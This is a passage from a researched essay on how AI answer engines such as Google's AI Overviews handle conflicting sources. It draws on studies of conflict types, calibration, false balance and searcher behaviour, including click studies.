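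Google is most cautious about questions that affect a person's health or money. It holds the sources for those answers to a higher standard, and many of the answers advise the reader to consult an expert or verify the information. When Google launched AI Mode, it applied much the same confidence test as for AI Overviews and showed ordinary search results when confidence was too low. Google doesn't present its answers on other topics as final either. Budaraju described an AI response as often "just the beginning of exploring a topic", and Stein also wanted people to click through and see the information for themselves.

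### A renamed capital and a glass of wine

Someone who looks up the capital of Kazakhstan may find pages that give Almaty, Astana or Nur-Sultan. The government moved the capital from Almaty in 1997 to a city it soon named Astana, then renamed that city Nur-Sultan in 2019 and Astana again in 2022. Each page may have been right when it was written, but only Astana is right today. A reader gains almost nothing by weighing these pages, and an engine that compares their dates can answer "Astana".

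The engine should settle the question here because the dates explain the disagreement. Nobody who knows about the renaming would still argue for Nur-Sultan. But an engine that always preferred the newest page would get the museum wrong, since the best evidence there is the oldest. The engine has to find out why the pages differ. If it traced 1987 to a copied miscount, it could give 1986 with confidence.

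Metzler and colleagues illustrated their proposal with a harder question, "What are the health benefits and risks of red wine?" Many studies have found less heart disease among light drinkers than among non-drinkers, but researchers disagree about why. Some think moderate drinking protects the heart. Others point out that light drinkers tend to be wealthier and healthier to begin with, and that some non-drinkers gave up alcohol because they were ill. A long trial that randomly assigned people to drink or abstain might settle the matter, but reading more web pages about the existing studies won't.

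Suppose the best possible reading of the evidence makes a benefit to the heart 60% likely. An engine that used all the evidence and answered "yes" would still have a 40% chance of being wrong, and a reader who saw only the "yes" would not know that.

Metzler and colleagues wanted an answer about wine to lay out the evidence for both benefits and risks, and thought that answers on controversial topics should cover both sides fairly. This follows from their own standard, since a good doctor asked about wine would tell the patient that specialists disagree. The engine could still settle part of the question, because researchers agree that heavy drinking is harmful.

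Even an engine designed only to leave genuine disputes open must decide which disputes are genuine. Pages that deny the Holocaust contradict pages by historians, and it would be wrong to summarize the two even-handedly. Google acknowledges a milder form of this problem in AI Mode, which may sometimes appear to equate things that are not equivalent.

### Track record and answerability

People who rely on a doctor can usually judge by more than the average quality of medical advice. The doctor has a record, and patients can ask for reasons or complain to someone who has to respond. An answer engine offers a weaker record and weaker ways to get reasons or a response to a complaint.

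Its record is short because Google keeps replacing the model. Oumi tested Gemini 2 in October 2025 and found 85% of the answers accurate. The 91% in February was for Gemini 3. Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May, and Schwartz mentions that a version of Gemini 4 reached Search in November. The newer models may well be better, but tests of older ones don't show how accurate they are. Google's explainer reports "major gains" in factuality but gives no figure.

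Google has also been reluctant to take responsibility for the content of its overviews. In July 2026 people noticed that asking whether it was acceptable to want only a white doctor produced a different response from asking the same about a Black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reported that Google blamed the websites that the overview had drawn on. A human expert who sided with one of two papers and then blamed its author for the verdict would soon lose clients. Google's systems selected the pages and wrote the response, so Google is at least morally responsible for that choice, whatever a court might decide about liability.

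Defenders of the engine can reply that people also rely on things that can't be held accountable. A cook trusts a thermometer because somebody tested it, and an engine is much easier to test than a person. Oumi put thousands of questions to Google twice in five months, which no doctor would agree to. Corrections can also spread further. Stein said that fixing one fault fixes "a whole part of the system", whereas a doctor who learns from a mistake mainly helps their own patients. If this is right, a published error rate could largely replace a reputation as a reason for trust.

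The reply is convincing where the tests match the use. Oumi's questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one accepted answer, and the overall score doesn't separate the questions on which web pages conflict from the rest. Before trusting an engine with disputed dates, a reader would want to know its error rate on them, measured again each time Google changes the model. Testers could produce that figure for museum openings, because archives and old newspapers can supply the correct answers, but they couldn't do the same for the effect of red wine on the heart, where they have no correct answer to mark the engine against.

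## The view that the engine should report the disagreement

The third view is that an engine should tell the reader when its sources disagree, and why, even when one side looks stronger. An engine that can't determine whether red wine protects the heart can still explain why researchers disagree about it. An engine might answer a question about the museum by saying that it opened in 1986, according to a newspaper printed the day after the opening, and add that several travel pages give 1987.

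Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2021), in *The dilemma of the direct answer*, traced how search engines went from listing sources to recommending one, and then to giving an answer taken from it. They argued that this has more drawbacks than people might expect, although users seem to prefer direct answers. Potthast had earlier described the dilemma in a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. A direct answer is quick and convenient but risks errors and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that the reader has fewer possible answers to consider. He noted that voice systems usually don't even convey that other answers exist. Reporting the disagreement is an attempt to keep most of the convenience, since the reader gets an answer at once and still learns that there is another.

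### What agreement between sources tells a reader

Readers can be more confident in an answer when the sources agree on it. Five independent pages that all give 1986 are stronger evidence for that year than three that give 1986 and two that give 1987. If an engine fetches conflicting pages and gives one year without mentioning the conflict, the reader loses that information about how confident to be, even when the year is right.

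An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an engine answers 100 questions. It is right 95% of the time on the 80 questions where its sources agree, and 65% of the time on the 20 where they disagree.

| Invented example | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence of a reader who knows only the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | 80 | 76 | 95% | 89% |
| Sources split | 20 | 13 | 65% | 89% |
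| All questions | 100 | 89 | 89% | 89% |

A reader who knows only the average has no reason to trust one answer more than another. Calibration is how closely a reader's confidence matches how often the reader is right. This reader is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions, but is 24 points overconfident on the 20 split ones and 6 points underconfident on the other 80. A notice on the split answers would correct both errors without changing any of the answers.

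The notices would also help readers find mistakes. Seven of the engine's 11 errors are on split questions, so a reader with time to check 20 answers could catch seven errors by checking the marked ones, but only about two by picking answers at random. The notices would therefore weaken one argument for simply accepting the engine's answers, which was that readers don't know which ones to investigate.

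The Brier score, a standard measure of how good someone's confidence is, puts a number on the gain. It is the average squared difference between the reader's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better:

without notices: 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.0979

with notices: 0.8 × (0.95 × 0.05) + 0.2 × (0.65 × 0.35) = 0.0835

The score improves by about 15%, and four-fifths of the improvement comes from the 20 split questions.

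The two accuracy rates are made up, but a 20% share of split questions is realistic. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched Google for about 1,500 factual questions that earlier researchers had labelled unambiguous. Paid annotators looked for different answers in the top ten results and found them for about 25% of the questions. A search for when the rapper Kendrick Lamar's first album came out, for example, returned pages pointing to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s. The test is loose because it counts any difference between answers as a conflict. Only one annotator looked at each question, and in a sample of 50, the annotators' judgements of whether there was a conflict matched an expert's only moderately well.

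Goldman's warning about copied pages applies here too. If an engine had fetched only the museum's website, the travel blog and the hotel's page, all three would have given 1987, and the engine would have had no conflict to report. A reader used to seeing notices of disagreement might then trust the wrong year more because there was no notice.

### Five ways in which pages can differ

The right way to report a difference depends on what caused it. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research paper, sorts differences between retrieved pages into five types and proposes how an answer should treat each one.

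| Type | How the pages relate | Example question | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | They give the same answer, perhaps in more or less detail | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | Their answers differ, but one person could accept them all | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate |
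| Conflicting opinions or research findings | They take sides that are incompatible | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Say that there is a debate and summarise the sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | The answer has changed, and some pages are old | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer, and mention older ones if useful |
| Misinformation | At least one page is probably wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong pages and answer from reliable ones |

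The advice-nurse numbers that serve different patients are complementary information, Kazakhstan's capital is outdated information, and the studies of wine and the heart are conflicting findings. The museum's opening date is misinformation, which in this scheme includes honest mistakes. For example, one page said *Prison Break* returned on 30 May 2017, which was the date of the last episode, when the series had returned on 4 April.

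For the museum, then, Cattan and colleagues would want the engine to answer 1986 and would not require it to mention 1987. Only one of their five types, conflicting opinions or findings, requires the answer to report a dispute. The scheme is therefore a compromise between letting the engine decide and having it report the disagreement. It spares readers a list of every typing error on the web. But a reader who sees only "1986" can't tell whether the engine left out a mistake or the correct date. The engine has a good case for leaving out 1987 if it has traced that date to a miscount, but not if it merely finds 1986 more likely.

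Telling the types apart can take more text than a search result usually shows. Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the first cars. The researchers therefore gave their models longer passages from each page. Google's AI Overviews start from snippets, and if those are as short as the ones on the results page, the model could mistake complementary dates for a conflict, or the reverse.

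### How well models handled the five types

To test models, Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS, with 458 queries and about nine Google results for each. Two annotators with expertise in linguistics independently chose a type for each query and then discussed their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. They labelled 161 queries as having no conflict, 115 as complementary, 115 as conflicting opinions or findings, 62 as outdated and five as misinformation. Cattan and colleagues think misinformation is rare among top results because search engines rank poor pages lower. The proportions don't show how often each type occurs in ordinary searches, because Cattan and colleagues drew the queries from collections known to produce conflicts.

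Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model at naming the type, matching the experts on 65.3% of queries. The researchers also had models write answers, and used a language model to judge whether each answer treated the disagreement as the scheme requires. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of answers did, depending on the model. The models were better at including the correct answer when a question had one, which they did about nine times in ten.

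Prompting a model to name the type of conflict before writing the answer raised the share of suitable answers by 9 percentage points on average. Giving it the experts' label raised the share by 24 points. The table shows the percentage of suitable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning mode on.

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Prompt includes the experts' type |
|---|---|---|---|
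| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Nearly all the improvement was on contested questions, where the share of suitable answers doubled. In the 40 failures that Cattan and colleagues read, answers to contested questions often gave a single viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one, while answers to settled questions often expressed doubt for no reason.

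### Newer ways to detect and sort conflicts

Newer models are somewhat better at naming the type of conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 406 of the CONFLICTS queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the experts on 70.0% of them, compared with 61.3% for a rerun of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper also tested 11 "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0%, answered in under a second and cost at most 41 cents per thousand queries. At that speed and price, an engine could check for conflicts on every search.

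Their results are less clear on whether naming the type leads to better answers. With one language model as the judge, labels predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of suitable answers from 87.9% to 91.6%. With another judge, the share fell from 91.1% to 89.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experts' labels helped under both judges. Cattan and colleagues had found only 65.7% of the same model's ordinary answers suitable, and Khatri and colleagues note that their own judge was more generous. The gap of more than 20 points suggests that what counts as "suitable" varies considerably with the judge.

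In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that handles conflicts between sources according to their type. When pages disagree about a fact, it scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and answers from the highest-scoring one. When the answer has changed over time, it prefers the latest source and notes the change. When opinions differ, it presents them all and names who holds them. The system answered 68.9% of questions correctly in one existing collection and 65.8% in another, between five and six percentage points more than the best rival method.

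Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on questions with inserted conflicts. Without the sorting step, accuracy fell by 7.9 points, because the system treated changes over time and differences of opinion as factual disputes. Without the notices that tell the reader about a conflict, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, but a language model's rating of the answers' transparency dropped from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. Because the notices add little accuracy, the case for them rests on calibration, as in the invented example, where they changed no answers.

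Training can also teach a model when to give no answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four small models to assess each document, name the type of conflict, and only then answer or refuse. They scored refusals with F1, which combines the share of a model's refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions it refused. A refusal was justified if the documents couldn't support an answer. The untrained models scored at most 0.429 out of 1, and the trained ones at least 0.826. Mishra and colleagues warn against refusing whenever sources disagree, since a careful answer is often still possible.

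Simply telling a model to be balanced seems to achieve much less. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) measured the share of claims in an answer that some of its sources support and others contradict. They had three models write short reports from conflicting pages on 100 topics. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 51.3% with no special instructions and 50.2% when told in detail to hedge, name its sources and point out conflicts. But the measure may understate the improvement. If a report states that one page gives 1986 and another 1987, the scoring program can split this into two claims and count both as contradicted, even though the report has told the reader about the conflict.

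Pointing out specific conflicts worked better. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues ran the same check on answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and asked the models to reconsider in light of the conflicts the check found. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. But in one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only importing or selling gum, not chewing it, then changed its answer because most of the pages wrongly said chewing was illegal.

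### Warnings that miss conflicts

*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) presents a system for searching collections of uploaded documents that lets the user resolve conflicts. When a new passage contradicts one already in the collection, the system shows the user both and lets them keep either, keep both, or write a replacement. If conflicting passages still turn up in a later search, it adds a warning to the answer, so a user who relies on these warnings also relies on the system to detect the conflicts.

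The check on new passages caught 67.4% of 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. It caught 75.2% of the explicit contradictions and 53.6% of those that took some reasoning to find. On uploaded documents, it typically missed pairs of passages that differed only in one name or number, because it detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. It could easily miss museum pages that give different years for the same reason.

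The second check, which produces the warnings on answers, found 65.3% of the conflicting pairs among passages retrieved for test questions, and 69.2% of the pairs it flagged did conflict. In the invented example, a detector with the same rates would mark 13 of the 20 split questions and about six of the 80 others. Unmarked answers would be right about 92% of the time overall, but answers to the seven split questions it missed would still be right only 65% of the time. A reader who trusted the absence of a warning would be 27 points overconfident about those seven, slightly worse than the 24 points with no warnings.

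Zahweh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably miss fewer conflicts. But any imperfect detector gives readers some false reassurance, so an engine that offers warnings should also publish how many conflicts it misses.

### False balance

Reporting a disagreement can mislead readers when one side is plainly wrong. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of bias in news writing, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible although the evidence clearly favours one. It traces the problem to a good journalistic habit, giving both sides, that writers apply to facts as well as opinions. It also warns that a false claim can sway readers even when a correction accompanies it. An answer that mentioned 1987 to reject it might therefore leave some people remembering 1987.

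Reporting disagreement is riskier when the science is settled. Science communication researchers have long warned that presenting a settled question as a debate makes the public underestimate how far scientists agree, according to *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). That paper tested whether language models resort to false balance when a user is sceptical of science, and unexpectedly found that this was not their main failing. An engine instructed to report every conflict might behave differently.

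People also complain about one-sided answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), participants rated AI responses on political topics, and one-sidedness was among the reasons for 49% of the ordinary responses they disliked and 45% of the disliked responses that were meant to be balanced. False balance was a separate complaint. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), an earlier study of answer engines, 19 of 21 participants found that replies on contested topics lacked a rounded view, and one noticed that the cited pages had covered both sides.

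How researchers score answers can encourage false balance. The ConflictScore measure treats a conspiracy website and a medical journal equally, as Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge, so developers who want their engine to score well on it would have a reason to make it report both. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) avoids this by scoring accuracy where one answer is right, and rewarding even use of the sources only where they are equally valid. This works in a test because the researchers already know which kind of conflict each question involves, whereas an engine answering the public has to determine that itself.

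Supporters of disclosure can reply that an engine can report a disagreement without giving each side the same weight. Like Shah and Bender, they can ask for more than a notice that sources disagree. The kind of document behind each side matters more than the number of documents. When annotators hired by Liu, Ning and colleagues chose an answer, their most common reason was that most of the pages gave it. If an engine reported that four pages give 1987 and two give 1986, many readers would probably pick the wrong year. A good report would include the fact that the evidence for 1986 is a newspaper from the time, and that the pages giving 1987 share a phrase and may have copied it. For Holocaust denial, it would state that the claim is false and that the historical evidence against it is overwhelming.

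### Longer answers and needless doubt

People mostly want short answers from an answer engine. Reporting a disagreement about a date, as in "1986, though some pages give 1987", adds only a second or two of reading. An honest account of the dispute over wine and the heart might need a paragraph, but a bare "yes" would leave out most of what researchers know. The engine could put the verdict first and the reasons underneath, so a reader in a hurry can stop early.

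Needless doubt is a bigger problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash named the type of conflict before answering, it did much better on contested questions but slightly worse on questions with no conflict. The gain was 37.1 points and the loss 3.7, so the two would cancel out at about ten questions without a conflict for every contested one. The benchmark had fewer than two. Ordinary searches may well have more than ten, in which case the method could worsen more answers than it improves.

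The estimate is rough, because the loss of 3.7 points is only about six answers out of 161. It also gives the two faults equal weight, although hiding a dispute over whether people with diabetes should fast could do harm, while unnecessary doubt about when the Titanic sailed is a nuisance. An engine could reasonably report even weak disagreement about health and money, but report disagreement about museum dates only when it has found a serious rival answer.

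### Sorting a conflict is also a judgement

Before an engine can report a disagreement properly, it has to decide what kind of disagreement it is, and that decision can settle the question. Cattan and colleagues count a lack of historical consensus as a conflict of opinion. An engine that put the museum's date in that category would present both years neutrally, while one that chose misinformation would give one year and could leave out the other. To choose between the categories, the engine must first judge whether one of the years is a mistake.

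The same choice matters more in medicine or politics. An engine that treats an unpopular but serious view as misinformation will leave it out of the answer, and one that treats a falsehood as an opinion will present it as a legitimate position. Khatri and colleagues warn that making conflicts easy to sort could help someone suppress minority viewpoints. Whoever writes the definitions would considerably influence which disputes the public hears about.

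People can apply the categories fairly consistently. Mishra and colleagues used the same five types, and their reviewers agreed on 95% of the examples considered for the benchmark and 83% of the training examples. But this doesn't show that the scheme is the right one, and other researchers divide conflicts differently. Wang and colleagues use three types. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses four, based on whether sources differ over timing, definitions, methods of measurement or plain reporting. Complete recall of the conflicting information averaged 38.9% across 32 models for disputes about measurement, but only 18.0% for plain disagreements in reporting, the group the museum's date would belong to.

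Models also have trouble recognising a single false page. Khatri and colleagues took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and rewrote one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these cases as misinformation, and the decision models labelled between 7.3% and 66.7%. The decision models usually gave misinformation a higher probability when a false page was present, even if they chose another label, so their probabilities were more informative than their final labels.

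An engine could use those probabilities to decide when to mention a disagreement. If it assigned a 90% probability to 1987 being a copying error, it could give 1986 alone. At 60%, it could give 1986 and mention the other year. Someone at the company would still have to set the threshold, so the engine would keep some power over which disputes people see. But a reader who learns about the second year can look for the newspaper and overrule the engine, even if the engine is wrong about why the pages differ.

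## Whether people weighed sources when they had a list

A reader who knows that web pages disagree about when the museum opened can look for the newspaper, but many people may not bother. Researchers studied how people use ranked lists long before AI Overviews existed, mostly by rearranging search results and watching what people did.

### Trust in the top of the list

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported an experiment that tracked the eye movements of college students using Google. According to the blog post *Google is not gospel* (2007), there were 22 students, all Cornell undergraduates. Each student had ten search tasks. Some saw Google's results in their usual order, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw all ten in reverse. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions under those links were less relevant to the task.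 When the order was worse, they examined the page more closely but still did less well.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, about 55% when moved to second place, and about 50% when moved to the bottom of the page. The students evidently considered both position and merit, since the result lost clicks when it was moved down but still got about half of them at the bottom. They also spent an average of 37.6 seconds on the reversed page, compared with 16.5 on the normal one, so a poor ranking did make them look harder.

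Schultheiß and colleagues concluded that relevance affected clicks more than position did, contrary to the 2007 result. But their participants were mainly students of library and information management or related subjects, who may search better than most people. The participants also rated the relevance of the results themselves, whereas Pan and colleagues had used outside judges. They gave these ratings after finishing each task, when they might already have known which page had the answer, and this could have made relevance look more influential than it was.

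Relevance is also different from reliability. One of the German tasks was to find the year a women's clinic was founded, a question with one accepted answer. For a question about when the Bob Marley Museum opened, a page that gives 1987 is as relevant as one that gives 1986. A student could be very good at choosing relevant pages and never notice that two of them conflict.

People might click near the top to save effort, or, as *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) suggests, because they take a high rank as a sign of expertise they can trust. Glick et al. found some evidence that rank works by directing scarce attention, but concluded that it attracts clicks mainly because people rely on the search engine's reputation in place of the reputations of individual websites. Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) likewise found that users trusted search engines considerably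 as gatekeepers and did not judge a page only by its content. Although Google's list only ordered the sources, many people seem to have treated a high position as a recommendation. This supports the objection that Google had already made the choice for them by ranking the sources.

### Whether the order changes opinions

If people trust the first results in a list, whoever controls the order could influence what they believe. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. They recruited 102 people around San Diego for each of three laboratory experiments on the 2010 Australian election, about which most participants knew little or nothing. Participants read short biographies of the rivals, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and then had up to 15 minutes to research them on a mock search engine that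 gave everyone the same 30 web pages. One group's list began with the pages most favourable to Gillard, another's began with those most favourable to Abbott, and a control group's order favoured neither.

In Epstein and Robertson's first experiment, the number of people in the two biased groups who said they would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 48.4% after the search. Three-quarters of those groups showed no awareness of the bias. In the second experiment, they disguised the bias by moving a page that supported the other candidate up to fourth place, and the rise was 63.3%. In the third experiment, they put such a page in third place, and the groups' voting choices no longer differed significantly. They called the influence of biased rankings the search engine manipulation effect.

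The percentages make the shift seem larger than it was, because they measure growth relative to the number of people who already preferred the favoured candidate. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) gives the full counts for a similar experiment on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. Of the 246 people in the biased groups, 124 held the favoured view before searching and 155 held it afterwards. The increase of 31 people is a 25.0% rise by the researchers' measure, but only 12.6% of everyone in those groups. Experiments on fracking and on whether people are born gay produced rises of 30.9% and 17.8%. Epstein and Li excluded anyone with strong opinions on the topic, and they ran the AI experiment in March 2016, when far fewer people had thought about the subject.

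People who change their minds after reading may still have weighed their sources. Someone who has read six pages in favour of Gillard and none against her has some reason to prefer her. To separate the effect of the order of results from the effect of the pages themselves, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, gave people with mild opinions ten results, with equal numbers for and against. They used five topics, including whether zoos should exist, and three degrees of bias in the order. Most participants changed their attitudes, but the order made no difference to the size of the change. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the view held by most of the pages they examined.

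*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) describes another test that showed people up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order. The bias helped predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to the articles. The order therefore seems to influence people mostly by determining which pages they read.

Searchers respond to what is on those pages, which is encouraging for anyone who wants them to decide between conflicting sources. But siding with the majority is a crude way to weigh sources when pages copy one another, as the museum pages may have done.

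### Searching to check a claim

Some people weigh sources much better than others. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched 45 people judge unfamiliar websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers looked at the site briefly, then opened new tabs to find out what other sources said about the organisation behind it, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better-founded conclusions in a fraction of the time. They also often looked down the results page before clicking on anything.

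Lateral reading resembles Goldman's advice to find out about the experts when their arguments are too hard to judge. A list of separate sources makes lateral reading easy for people who know how to do it. But historians, who evaluate sources for a living, often failed to do it, so it is probably uncommon among the public.

Telling people to search is no substitute for getting them to weigh sources. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people in the United States judged whether popular news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In two experiments, one group searched online before deciding and another did not. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table shows how many percentage points searching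 added to the share of judgements that an article was true.

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Same people, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Separate groups, with browsing records | +10.7 | +15.0 |

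Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. It also raised belief in true ones, although the increases in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. This may be partly because finding almost any coverage makes a story seem more credible. But when people reconsidered an article they had already judged, searching raised belief in false stories more than in true ones. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer the other way.

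The search results may explain this. In the browsing records, 38% of people checking a false article saw at least one unreliable news site in Google's top ten results, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. The wording of the search made a large difference. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned no unreliable sites, but 63% of those that included "engineered famine" did. About 9% of all searches used an article's exact headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

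Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Since people chose their own search terms, this doesn't prove that the bad results caused the false beliefs. Even people who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe a false article as people who hadn't searched at all.

Searching can help people judge misleading content. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after looking for information online, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers were already sceptical, however, so the search mostly confirmed their doubts.

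### Clicks with and without an AI Overview

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of those visits, the Pew figure that Delaney quoted. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

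These figures don't show that overviews caused the difference, because Google shows overviews more for some kinds of searches than others. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But they collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google criticised the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

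In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested for cause and effect by hiding overviews at random. They recruited 1,065 Chrome users in the United States, who installed a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed any overview and moved the links up to fill the space. Over 95% of the people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Agarwal and Sen had hoped for about 1,500 participants. They had registered their main measures in advance, in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

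In the first draft, searches that triggered an overview averaged 0.61 clicks on unpaid links when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it didn't. PPC Land reports revised figures of 0.62 and 0.37, and the abstract of the revised paper, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026), reports a 39.8% fall in these clicks. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

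The draft found almost no effect when the overview appeared further down the page. When it was at the top, the first link below it lost the most clicks, which fell from 0.23 per search to 0.12. Clicks on the sources cited within overviews made up for little of this loss, and Agarwal and Sen later reported that those links received about 8% of all clicks.

After the two weeks, people with and without overviews gave Google almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, at about 4 out of 5. This counts against the claim by Metzler and colleagues that a list places a significant burden on searchers. If it does, the people who went back to lists didn't notice. The two groups may still have differed in how accurate their conclusions were, because nobody tested what they had learned.

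People sent to AI Mode clicked on outside pages 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as normal, and were much less satisfied. Many left the study or got around the extension, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the other two groups.

### How often people opened a second page

Agarwal and Sen's figures also imply that, when the overview was hidden, people opened more than one page in at most about 16% of the searches that would have shown one. Of these searches, 54% led to no clicks and 46% led to at least one. The average was 0.62 clicks per search, which is 0.16 more than if each of the 46% had led to exactly one click. Those extra clicks would come from 16% of searches if no search had more than two clicks, and from fewer if some did.

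| For every 100 searches that trigger an overview | Overview hidden | Overview shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links | 62 | 37 |
| Searches with at least one click | 46 | 27 |
| Searches with two or more clicks, at most | 16 | 10 |

Showing the overview removed 25 clicks per 100 searches. Nineteen of these were the first click of a search and six were later clicks, so the overview mostly replaced reading one page rather than comparing several. The number of pages people typically open doesn't seem to have changed much over the years. The German students in 2016 opened 1.4 results per task, and people who clicked at all with the overview hidden averaged about 1.35 clicks.

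The panel study suggests that people click even less, since they clicked a result in only 15% of visits to pages without an overview. Much of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. Chapekis and colleagues recorded 91,121 visits to results pages but only 68,879 distinct searches, and they counted only what a person did immediately after each visit. Agarwal and Sen counted every click that followed a search and included only desktop users.

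Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether people weigh sources. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, checked clicks against eye movements and relevance ratings, and called clicks "informative but biased". Someone who opens two pages may not be comparing them. They may leave the first because it doesn't mention the museum, then accept the year given in the second without question.

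People can also compare sources without clicking. In the German experiment, when results were in the normal order, people often looked at the second result but clicked it far less than the first. A searcher who sees 1986 in one description and 1987 in the next has found the conflict without opening a page. Others may open one page, reword the search and open another, which would count as two searches with one click each. The 16% limit therefore applies only to opening several pages from the same search, and the amount of comparing could be higher or lower.

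None of these click studies looked separately at searches where sources conflicted, so any estimate has to combine figures from different places. Liu, Ning and colleagues found different answers in the top ten results for about 25% of their factual questions. If people open a second page as often on those questions as on others, at most four searches in 100 would involve both a conflict and a second page, or two or three in 100 when an overview is on the screen. In some of those searches, both pages would give the same answer, as the museum's website and the hotel's page do.

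On this evidence, people seldom compared sources when they had a list, so little comparison is lost when an answer replaces it. Most opened one page or none, and the page they opened was often Google's first result. This undermines any defence of the list that assumes searchers usually compared sources. It is a weaker objection to the argument that people should be able to compare them, because a minority did, and fact-checkers did it well.

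## How answer engines choose between conflicting sources

If most people open one page or none, they depend on the engine to detect when its sources disagree and to pick the right one. Google hasn't published a rule for this, and Robby Stein didn't offer one when he raised the case of a review that contradicts the manufacturer. Outside researchers have studied the choice in two ways. Some give language models conflicting texts in a laboratory and change one detail at a time. Others send thousands of questions to live engines and record the answers, which is more realistic but shows less about why an engine chose one claim over another.

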